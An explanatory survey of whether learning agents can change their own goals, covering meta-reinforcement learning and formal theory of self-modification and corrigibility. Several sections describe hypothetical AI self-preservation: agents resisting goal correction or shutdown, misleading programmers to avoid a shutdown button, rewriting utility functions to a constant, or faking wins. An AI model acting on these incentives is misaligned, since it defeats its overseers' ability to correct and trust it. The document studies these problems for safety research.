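# Can learned agents change their own goals through meta-learning, and what would make such change reliable?

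## What it means for a learning agent to change its own goals

A learning agent is a program that takes actions, observes the results and adjusts its later choices. In most such systems, people decide what counts as success, and the agent learns only how to achieve it better. Researchers have also asked whether an agent can reliably change what it pursues when circumstances change. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is relevant because it trains a system to keep adapting after its designers have stopped training it, and its goals might be among the things that adapt. The question has become practical because some agents built on large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots, can rewrite their own standing instructions.

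### Reward, policy, training and utility

Much of the formal work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent finds the environment in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to that step. A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, one run from start to finish:

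$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, gives later rewards less weight. For a robot that carries parcels around an office building, $R$ might give one point for each parcel delivered to the right desk and subtract a little for each minute the delivery takes.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) note in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that, in the standard set-up, the agent receives rewards for the steps it takes but has no access to the function that produces them. The reward function therefore shapes the policy from outside, and nothing guarantees that the policy will contain a copy of it. After training, an engineer could delete the delivery robot's reward function and the robot would keep delivering.

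A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but it belongs to a theory of choice in which a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which an agent is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is maximising this function predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Reward is a signal that designers use in training, while utility on this definition is a hypothesis about the finished agent, so the two can differ. The hypothesis can also be uninformative. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze without cheese, every path serves the goal of getting cheese equally well, so an observer cannot distinguish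 a searching mouse from an aimless one.

### Four places where a goal can sit

A goal is whatever an agent acts to bring about, a definition broad enough to cover all these systems. Where a system stores its goal affects who can change it and whether anyone can see the change.

A learning agent's goal can be located in a reward function. In classical reinforcement learning, that function is part of the environment. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) contrasts this with autotelic agents, which set their own tasks and contain both the reward function and a mechanism for picking goals. Colas and colleagues write such an agent's goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the target, such as a position in a maze or a sentence, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. An agent could change the description and keep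 its way of measuring progress, or it could make the more serious change of altering the measure itself.

A goal can also sit in the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Such a goal is a disposition that isn't written in any text, and changing it normally takes more training. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a paper on persistent autonomous agents, distinguishes memory in weights, context, latent states and external files, and notes that people can edit, inspect and correct these forms to different degrees.

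A language model can also hold a goal in a third place, its context, or prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that every call to the model starts from scratch, with only its weights and the text in its context window to go on. A user can therefore give the model a new goal in one sentence, but the model loses that goal if the text stating it drops out of the window during a long job.

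An agent's files can persist beyond its context window. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term controller files for files of policy and operating procedure that are always in an agent's context. A well-known example is SOUL.md in OpenClaw, software for running personal agents. OpenClaw's template for the file invites the agent to update it as it learns who it is, and includes a request to tell the user if it does. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the software inserts the file into normal sessions, and users should fill it with tone, opinions and boundaries. The format also allows objectives, though. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that denied agents write access to SOUL.md in an attempt to prevent personality drift.

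One agent can have goals in several of these places, and they can conflict. A robot whose weights favour speed may be prompted to take the quiet corridor. Rewriting the prompt or the file doesn't change the weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists the model, context, tools and architecture as parts of an agent that can change. A new tool may widen what an agent can do without changing its goals.

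### Selecting, inferring and replacing a goal

Suppose the lift in an office building breaks down, so a delivery robot heads for the ramp instead. The robot has changed a subgoal, but its standard of success is still getting parcels to the right desks. This kind of change is goal selection. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes instrumental goals, which are means to something else, from terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. Goal selection changes only instrumental goals.

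Now suppose the owner marks certain parcels "urgent". The robot at first delivers these on the spot, rolling into meetings to do it. After some complaints it works out that the owner meant "before noon". The owner wanted the same thing all along, and only the robot's estimate of it moved. This is goal inference. In the language of probability, the robot starts with a prior over candidate reward functions and updates it on the data $D$ that it gathers:

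$$p(R|D) \propto p(D|R)\,p(R)$$

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes adaptation to a new task in much this way. The agent does not know which task it faces, or that task's reward function, and a probability distribution over possible tasks can summarize what it has learned so far.

Goal replacement changes the standard by which the agent's behavior is judged. For example, the robot might stop valuing delivery and come to value a full battery instead, so it sits on its charger while parcels pile up. This behavior counts as success under the new reward function, though it would have been a failure under the old one.

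These changes can look the same from outside. A robot that stays on its charger on a Friday afternoon may be saving power for Monday's deliveries, it may have learned that its owner dislikes deliveries after three, or it may no longer have delivering parcels as a goal. An experimenter would have to intervene to tell these apart. If the robot was only saving power, it should set off once its battery is full and a delivery is due. If it had learned the owner's preference, it should set off when the owner says that this parcel must go now. If it stays on the charger in both cases, its goal has more likely been replaced, although a mechanical fault could also explain the behavior.

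Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole scheme. They ask how anyone could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, and they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure because it expresses the fit between a formal model and the system it models. In the delivery robot's case, guiding visitors instead of delivering parcels is goal replacement if its original goal was "deliver parcels", but goal selection if that goal was "be useful around the office". The objection is a good one against anyone who claims to have identified an agent's one true goal from its behaviour. It is weaker against the narrower question of whether the standard that designers wrote down beforehand still governs what the agent does, because the designers have already fixed the level of description.

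### Meta-learning as two nested loops

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy. Meta-reinforcement learning produces a procedure for learning policies. It has an inner loop, which learns within one task, and an outer loop, which improves the way the inner loop learns across many tasks. For the delivery robot the process would run as follows:

1. The designers prepare a range of tasks, $p(\mathcal{M})$. Each task $\mathcal{M}$ is a simulated building with its own floor plan and its own rule about which parcels matter most.
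2. The outer loop draws one building and starts the inner loop in it. The inner loop is a learning procedure $f_\theta$, and the numbers $\theta$ determine how it learns.
3. The inner loop runs for a lifetime, which may consist of several episodes in the same building. It turns the data so far into settings for the policy, $\phi = f_\theta(D)$. The robot acts on them and collects more data.
4. The outer loop adds up the rewards from that lifetime and adjusts $\theta$ so that later lifetimes go better.
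5. After many buildings the designers freeze $\theta$ and put the robot in a building it has never seen. From then on only the inner loop runs.

Beck and colleagues write the quantity that the outer loop maximises as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{\tau \in D_{K:H}} G(\tau)\,\middle|\, f_\theta, \mathcal{M}\right]\right]$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the discounted reward from one episode, $H$ is the length of the lifetime in episodes and $K$ is the number of opening episodes that do not count. With $K$ above zero the robot can afford to explore a building before anyone scores it.

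Two standard designs store what an agent learns about a new goal in different places. MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) stores it in the policy's weights. Its inner loop is an ordinary training step that changes those weights, and its outer loop learns a starting point from which one or a few such steps produce a large improvement. In RL², the inner loop is a recurrent network, which stores what it learns in a running internal state. The network updates this state at every step from its latest observation, action and reward, and keeps it from one episode to the next. Its weights stay fixed during a lifetime, and the state is lost when the lifetime ends.

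In a deployed agent, the inner loop is where a goal could change. The basic set-up trains this loop to infer the goal. The robot discovers from its rewards which parcels count in this building, and Beck and colleagues include the latest reward among the agent's observations so that it can make this inference. If nobody supplies rewards after deployment, an agent that depends on them loses its evidence about the goal.

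The criterion of the outer loop normally stays fixed. Designers choose the tasks and their reward functions, and the outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to score well on them. It can still give the inner loop a separate criterion. Intrinsic reward is a signal inside the agent that guides its learning and may differ from the extrinsic reward, the score by which the designers define the task. If the inner process is itself an optimiser, its objective may differ from the outer criterion, a possibility that AI safety researchers discuss under the name mesa-optimisation. Self-generated motivation is a stronger notion, in which the agent pursues goals that it forms, evaluates and revises itself. Researchers disagree about how much must originate in the agent before the motivation counts as its own.

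According to Beck and colleagues, meta-learning lets an agent learn new tasks faster but requires far more training data and sacrifices some generality. RL² in particular may adapt poorly to tasks outside the range it trained on. The same limit should apply to goals. If a robot has learned to switch between parcel priorities in a thousand buildings, that is no evidence that it can adapt to a building whose owner wants no deliveries at all.

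Agents that edit their own files add another kind of loop. In Das and colleagues' scheme, a reflection step logs lessons from experience and feedback, and a promotion step writes them into controller files, memory or tools, leaving the weights unchanged. Designers can write such a procedure by hand, so an agent that rewrites its instructions has not necessarily meta-learned to do so.

### Four tests of reliable goal modification

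An agent changes its goals reliably if it does so when circumstances warrant it and only then. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque built a formal theory of intention around a similar idea, that one specifies how committed an agent is by stating when it can drop a goal. The robot might be allowed to drop its goal once the parcel has arrived or the owner has cancelled the delivery. An agent can fail by keeping a goal it should have dropped or by dropping one it should have kept, and a study that measures only one of these errors can make an agent that often makes the other look reliable. *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a position paper by Dusparic and Cardozo, sets out the judgements involved. The system has to notice that it cannot reach the goal, decide whether reaching part of it is better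 than failing, and then find a substitute or propose one to a human. The paper adds that a goal's specification can state whether the system may modify the goal, so whether a change is warranted can also depend on permission.

The change should also apply only where it is needed. A robot that learns to leave parcels at reception for one absent employee should not start leaving everyone's parcels there. Das and colleagues focus on this failure, in which an update that helps with one task carries over to others where it is inappropriate.

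The change also has to persist in new situations. If the robot has learned that "urgent" means before noon, it should act on that in another building, when another owner phrases the request differently, and under time pressure. Success in the setting where the agent learned the new goal is weak evidence, because a memorised response and a real change of goal would produce the same behaviour there.

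Finally, people must be able to correct the change afterwards. An agent's willingness to let its designers correct or change its goals is usually called corrigibility. How easily a change can be undone depends on where the goal is stored. An operator can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds, but undoing a change in weights takes an earlier copy or more training. *Ouroboros* (2026) presents a coding agent that may rewrite its own code and prompts under a written constitution. The constitution keeps shutdown, rollback and replacement under the operator's control, and forbids any code, prompt or argument that would delay an emergency stop. These rules are design requirements, and experiments are needed to test whether an agent still follows them after its goals have changed.

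### What each kind of evidence could settle

Formal theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as whether an agent that maximises expected utility would ever choose to alter its utility function, but not whether a trained network meets those assumptions. Experiments with learned rewards can show whether an outer loop can produce a useful internal standard, although the outer loop still selects standards by the designers' score. To find out which goal an agent learned, researchers place it in situations where two goals that coincided in training require different actions. This gives evidence about the third test, new situations, more than about deliberate change. Agents that set their own tasks give the richest evidence on goal selection, but researchers need to check in each case whether the rule for choosing tasks can also change.

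Experiments with language-model agents test most directly whether goals change only when they should, because the experimenter can control both the pressure to drift and the legitimate reason to switch. Agents that rewrite their own files leave a record that people can read, and an otherwise identical agent without editing rights shows what the agent would have done without those changes. Such comparisons help assess the extent of goal changes and their correction. Tests of planning and self-correction examine a precondition for changing goals well, since an agent that cannot detect its own errors has a poor basis for deciding that its goal needs changing.

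Behaviour alone may mislead in all of these experiments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as systems grow more capable, good performance becomes a weaker sign of alignment, the match between a system's goals and what people intend. A system with the wrong objective may behave helpfully when that serves the objective. Researchers can also look inside the network, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such probes depend on assumptions about what a goal is. Observing agents in real use covers longer periods and messier conditions than any laboratory test, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but usually without the controls that would identify their cause.

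## Formal theory: when would a rational agent change its goals?

Most formal work on goal change begins with an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose one of its actions is to rewrite its utility function. The agent could evaluate this action using either its current utility function or the new one. The two can lead to opposite choices, and much of the theory concerns which one the agent uses.

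### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to keep its goals. When a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterwards. Faster algorithms would therefore benefit it for the rest of its existence, but new goals may make it behave badly for just as long, judged by its present goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. Before the change, the agent can predict that it would burn books, and it judges that outcome as an agent that loves them. This gives it a reason to protect its utility function, even though nobody designed it to value stability.

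The argument requires the agent to have a utility function. Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem, according to which an agent that does not behave as if it maximises some expected utility is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. He argues that a system that can inspect itself would have an incentive to remove such flaws, as long as the repair does not take too many resources. Self-repair would therefore move a system towards the consistency the theorem describes, but a real system may stop well short of it if further repairs would take too many resources.

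Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies the argument to a chess robot whose owner tries to make it value checkers as well. The robot would resist because valuing checkers would lead it to play less chess. The owner's reasons for the change, however good, would not affect the robot's decision, because its utility function counts only chess games won.

Omohundro allows for exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding every moment at which the stored function equals zero. A utility function could also take up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting the unused parts. An agent in a conflict could deter its opponents by adopting, and showing them, a desire to retaliate even at a loss to itself, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. The later essay adds bargains made under pressure. A system that has become very poor might accept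 payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept altered goals to avoid destruction. In these bargains the agent still decides by its old goals, and it gives up part of what it values because it would lose more by refusing.

### A model in which actions rewrite the goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics and looked for the cases where it fails. In their model every action has two parts:

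$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\, u_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check{a}_t$, is an ordinary act in the world, such as moving a knight. The second part selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step. An agent can keep its current function by selecting $u_{t+1} = u_t$. The environment then returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, total discounted utility cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

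Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. If an agent with unlimited access to its own goals would not change them, an agent with less access would not either. They measure performance by the first utility function, $u_1$, which they assume for this purpose captures what the designers want.

They then compare three ways in which an agent could estimate the value of an action. Let $h$ be the history so far and $h'$ the history after the action and the next observation. The symbol $V$ stands for the expected discounted utility of everything later, and its superscript shows which policy the agent assumes will be choosing the actions:

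$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{next}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(h')\right]$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also scores every step by its current function, but accounts for the fact that a modified successor will act differently.

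The paper's running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for making legal moves and winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Some invented numbers show how the three agents would treat the bug. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and we count rewards from the first step after the choice. Honest play earns 0.6 a step by the original function, for a discounted total of $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. After the rewrite, the successor has no reason to play well, so it earns only 0.1 a step by the original function, for a total of 1. It earns 1 a step by its new function, for a total of 10.

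| Agent | Standard for judging the future | Policy it expects to act | Honest play | Rewriting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future function | its present one | 6 | 10 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | the present function | its present one | 6 | 6 | may do either |
| Realistic | the present function | the successor's | 6 | 1 | refuses |

The ignorant agent's second 6 is a mistake because the agent predicts that it will keep playing good chess after removing its reason to do so.

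Theorem 14 of the paper shows that rewriting its utility function is optimal for the hedonistic agent from any history. A policy that always installs the function "1 whatever happens" scores 1 at every future step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can score higher. Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds for a version of the agent that correctly predicts its successor's actions, so better foresight does not solve the problem. In the worst case, the modified agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its guaranteed score, and it may be hard to stop.

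Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent has no preference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone. This agent assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. If two policies act identically in the world and differ only in one self-modification, it therefore predicts the same future for both and values them equally. Such an agent may damage itself by accident, because it cannot predict how a modification will change its behaviour and so has no reason to avoid a harmful one.

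Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by $u_1$, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by $u_1$. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act worse, by $u_1$, after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation nonzero probability, choosing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the present policy. An optimal agent will not choose it, so the successor it does choose must also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to that successor.

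This theorem has two limits that matter for reliability. It covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may behave badly in situations that should never arise. It also protects only the utility function, so a realistic chess agent will not rewrite its goal but might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

### Proof conditions, and who can read the agent

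Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design, addresses the same problem by requiring proof. The machine may rewrite any part of its source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that this rule also covers the utility function, which the machine can replace only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the current one. The design assumes that the machine can describe its environment and its own workings precisely enough to prove theorems about them. An agent in an office or on the internet can rarely do this, so it would reject many changes that would have helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent, drops the proof requirement and instead tests its rewrites on programming tasks. The proof requirement also doesn't protect against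 a badly chosen first goal, because the machine would only have to prove that its rewrites serve that goal.

Hibbard's own result, which needs no search for proofs, is that his agent, which chooses each action together with the policy it will follow next, never modifies itself. If the agent strictly preferred a different successor at some point, that successor would have to do strictly better than the original policy after at least one possible observation. This is impossible because the original policy already picks the best available combination of action and successor at every point. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an agent that changes policy only for a strict improvement, and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program.

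Everitt and colleagues object that Hibbard's result depends heavily on the second assumption. An agent that breaks ties in favour of staying as it is will not change even when it is ignorant, so Hibbard has shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone. Their Theorem 16 allows any tie-breaking rule and still shows that all the agent's choices are safe by $u_1$. This guarantee is more useful to a designer because it rules out the bad cases.

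The theorems on stable goals hold only if nobody else can read the agent's goals and respond to them. Everitt and colleagues similarly assume that the agent's observations cannot depend on how it has modified itself. Omohundro's bargains violate the requirement that nobody else can respond to the agent's goals. If the chess agent's owner threatens to unplug it unless it accepts the rewrite, refusing is worth 0 and accepting is worth 1, so the realistic agent accepts. Its decision rule is the same, and only the consequences of refusing have changed. An agent that keeps its goals in a text file that its operator reads does not meet the requirement either.

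### What a stable goal costs

The realistic agent is safe only to the extent that its initial utility function is right. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers have made a mistake in that function and try to correct it, the agent will resist, for the same reason it refused the rewrite in the chess example. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

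Learning about values is also at risk. Suppose the designers intend the agent to start with a rough utility function and replace it with better ones as it learns what people want. Each replacement is a loss according to the agent's current function, so a realistic agent would modify itself to stop learning.

Uncertainty about which goal is right can give a rational agent reason to reconsider its own. In another example with invented numbers, two agents each decide whether to investigate what their goal should be. Investigating lowers an agent's utility by 0.1. Serving the right goal adds 1, and serving the wrong one adds nothing.

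The first agent is certain that its goal is A. If it stays as it is, it expects to earn 1. It predicts that the inquiry would leave it pursuing A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and only A counts as success by its standard. The agent declines the inquiry because its expected value is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 - 0.1 = 0.5$, which is less than 1.

The second agent is unsure which goal is right. It gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and it expects an inquiry to reveal the right one. If it stays with A, its expected value is 0.6. If it inquires, it will serve the right goal either way, so its expected value is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ after deducting 0.1 for the inquiry. So it inquires, and with probability 0.4 it ends up pursuing B.

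An observer would see the same risk of a switch from A to B in both inquiries, but the switch would be goal replacement for the certain agent and goal inference for the uncertain one. The arithmetic also shows that the uncertain agent will inquire only while its confidence in A is below 0.9. Above that level it behaves like the certain agent, even if its confidence is unjustified.

Dewey turned this idea into a design in 2011. In Hibbard's summary, Dewey's agent has a pool of candidate utility functions $U_i$ and a probability for each, which depends on the behaviour it has observed. It acts to maximise the weighted average

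$$\sum_i P(U_i \mid h)\, U_i(h)$$

This formula is one fixed function of the agent's history, and it includes learning, so a realistic agent that protects the whole formula will also protect its ability to learn. The agent that stops learning has a reason to prevent updates because its designers overwrite one utility function with the next. If they instead build the uncertainty into one function that includes all the candidates from the start, the agent has a reason to seek out evidence.

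The design works only if the pool contains a good candidate and the rule for weighing evidence is sound. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that the second condition can fail. They imagine an agent told to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, whose designers assume that people can always steer it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them. Its rule treats their protest as information about satisfaction and gives them no authority to change the rule. An agent that is uncertain about its goals can therefore accept evidence about them while resisting changes to the rule it uses to interpret that evidence.

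### Letting someone else change the goal

Soares and colleagues list four requirements for corrigibility, or openness to correction. The agent must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other agents. The first requirement concerns the moment of correction itself, but the others have to hold earlier, while the agent still has time to prevent the correction.

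Soares and colleagues reject the remedy of adding penalties to the utility function, for example for deceiving the programmers. The agent would still gain from keeping its programmers misinformed, so it would look for ways to influence their beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers compare adding penalties to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They aim instead for an agent that has no incentive to misinform its programmers to begin with.

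They study the problem in a small model with a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, the programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. The designers have an ordinary utility function $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a second function $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent does the following:

- it shuts down if someone presses the button;
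- it has no incentive to prevent the press;
- it has no incentive to cause the press;
- it builds other agents only if they obey the button too;
- otherwise it maximises $U_N$.

The simplest combination applies $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. The problem is how large to make the reward for shutting down. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 6 from ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is one half. It can reduce that chance to one in ten by misleading its programmers, or raise it to nine in ten by alarming them. Either action lowers its utility by 1.

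If shutting down is worth 0, honest behaviour has an expected value of $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 0 = 3$ and misleading the programmers yields $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 4.5$, so the agent misleads them. If shutting down is worth 20, honest behaviour yields 13 and alarming the programmers yields $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18.5$, so the agent tries to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues prove that both tendencies hold in general. Even when an action reduces the agent's other rewards, it is worthwhile if it makes a button press less likely and the shutdown reward is low enough, or if it makes a press more likely and the shutdown reward is high enough.

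In this illustration, the agent does best by behaving honestly if the reward for shutting down is between 3.75 and 6.25. The less utility the agent loses by manipulating the button press, the narrower this range becomes, until only 6 remains, the utility it expects from ordinary work. In their small model, Soares and colleagues set the reward at this level, the most utility the agent could obtain if nobody pressed the button. The agent then gains nothing by making the press more or less likely.

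Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already worked out the general method. Let $X$ be an event that either happens or does not, such as the signal for a shutdown. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that point. Let $U(E_1)$ be their average utility if the event happens, and $U(E_0)$ their average utility if it does not. In every world $\omega$ where the event happens, the new utility function is

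$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

and everywhere else it equals the old one. The correction makes the two averages equal. Armstrong proves that an agent with this function makes the same decisions before $X$ whatever the probability of $X$ is. He recommends an event whose probability the agent cannot influence or predict, such as a quantum measurement, partly because the correction involves dividing zero by zero if the agent becomes certain of the outcome.

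The same technique could be used to change an agent's goals as well as to shut it down. Arbital's AI alignment entry *Utility indifference* describes a switch that moves an agent from one utility function to another. The agent should neither block nor trigger the switch, and should want it to keep working if the agent modifies itself. With such a switch, someone else could replace the agent's goals without the resistance that Theorem 16 leads us to expect.

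The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Indifference removes the agent's reason to interfere with the button, but it gives the agent no reason to repair a broken button or to make sure the programmers have good information when they decide whether to press it. Armstrong finds it plausible that a self-improving agent would preserve the correction term in each new version of itself, but he does not prove it, and he warns that the agent might defeat the term's purpose in some other way. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all five of their requirements, even in this small model.

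### Agents that are only nearly rational

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what remains of the guarantee if the agent makes small errors. Their main case is an agent whose choices cost it at most a small amount $\epsilon$ of expected discounted utility compared with the best possible choices. They prove that, by step $t$, the policy it has adopted may be worse than its original policy, in expectation, by as much as

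$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This happens because the agent discounts future losses. A loss of size $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of $\epsilon$ today can install a successor that will do very badly much later, as long as the discounted loss stays within $\epsilon$.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the agent can lose at most 10. The bound on its loss reaches about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and the maximum after 66. An agent that cares more about the future deteriorates more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same error, the bound takes over 900 steps to reach its maximum. Tětek and colleagues also show that some agents do become about this bad, so the bound is nearly exact.

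Losses from errors of knowledge, by contrast, don't grow with time. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is off by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, its loss stays below $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 with the same numbers. Such an agent modifies itself only in ways that are acceptable under its slightly wrong utility function, so the original error doesn't compound. The same holds for slightly wrong beliefs about the world and for an agent that discounts the future too steeply. A badly wrong initial utility function would still cause a large loss from the start.

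These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that most agents need not do so badly. Their model allows unlimited self-modification, puts a hard cap on errors instead of letting them vary at random, and includes no operator who could step in. They regard the lack of an operator as an argument for more research on corrigibility. The result still shows that a nearly rational agent won't necessarily keep its goals nearly as well as a perfectly rational one. A nearly rational agent could lose its goals without wanting to change them, through a series of modifications whose harms always looked small and distant.

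### Goals about how goals change

All these designs try either to fix an agent's goals or to leave changes to someone else. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) expects advanced systems to revise their goals anyway and doubts that unchangeable components will prevent it. A system's adaptable parts could find ways around the fixed parts, and the system could bargain with people or bribe them to alter the fixed parts. He proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change.

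One kind of metagoal aims at stability. It requires a way of measuring the distance $d$ between two sets of goals, and it tells the system to make each change smaller than the one before by a constant factor $c$ below 1:

$$d(G(t+N),\, G(t)) < c \cdot d(G(t),\, G(t-N))$$

Here $G(t)$ is the system's goals at time $t$, and $N$ is the interval between comparisons. If the first change has size 1 and $c$ is one half, the next must be smaller than 0.5, the one after that smaller than 0.25, and so on. The changes then add up to less than 2, however long the system runs. Goertzel draws on the contraction mapping theorem, which guarantees that a process settles at a single point if it keeps shrinking distances in this way. Random disturbances would prevent a real system's goals from becoming completely fixed, so he expects them to settle into small fluctuations.

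The other kind of metagoal lets goals keep changing at a controlled pace. In one version, the distance between the goals at the start and end of each interval may not exceed a limit $k$. Goertzel also considers systems that revise the metagoal itself and their way of measuring distance as they become more capable.

He only sketches his proofs, and he lists several ways the argument can fail. The metagoal may have too little influence on what the system does, or lose its influence over time. Noise or rare catastrophes may push the goals apart faster than the metagoal pulls them together. The system may jump suddenly between very different sets of goals. The measure of distance may also leave out what matters, and this looks like the deepest problem. To apply the measure to a delivery robot, someone would have to decide which is closer to "deliver parcels": "deliver parcels and read the letters"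 or "deliver parcels by noon". The mathematics doesn't determine the answer.

Neither kind of metagoal depends on whether a change is warranted. An agent with the stability metagoal would accept large changes early in its life and only tiny ones later, so it would resist a justified correction that arrived late. A limit on the pace of change still lets the agent's goals end up anywhere, given enough time. With a limit of 0.1 per interval, they could move a distance of 10 in a hundred intervals. The limit does give people time to notice the change and step in, provided that the agent still lets them.

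### From ideal agents to trained networks

For a system with an explicit utility function and a planner, these theorems can serve as design rules. The planner should predict how a modified successor would behave, judge the result by the current utility function, and represent any uncertainty about values inside that function. The theorems can also refute general claims. The hedonistic agent shows that greater intelligence doesn't automatically make goals stable, and the agent that gives people drugs shows that uncertainty about values isn't enough to make an agent correctable.

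These results are harder to apply to trained networks. Everitt and colleagues observe that, when self-modification is impossible, every policy is optimal for some utility function, because one can always choose a function that assigns maximum utility to whatever the policy does. Any network can therefore be described as a utility maximiser, and that description alone cannot be used to predict its behaviour. To apply Theorem 16, one would have to show three things that training on a reward signal does not guarantee: that the network compares possible futures by some standard, that this standard is simpler than a list of the network's own habits, and that the network can predict how a modification would change its behaviour.

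Meta-learning raises a further difficulty because an agent may change goals without modifying itself in the formal sense. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a policy maps the agent's whole history to its next action. They point out that ordinary learning algorithms do not modify themselves, because one fixed rule determines how the agent's behaviour changes with experience. The same is true of a recurrent network that has learned to learn and then runs with frozen weights. It follows a single policy even if it pursues different goals at different times. Goal preservation would become an issue only if the network could change its weights, its code or the standing instructions it acts on.

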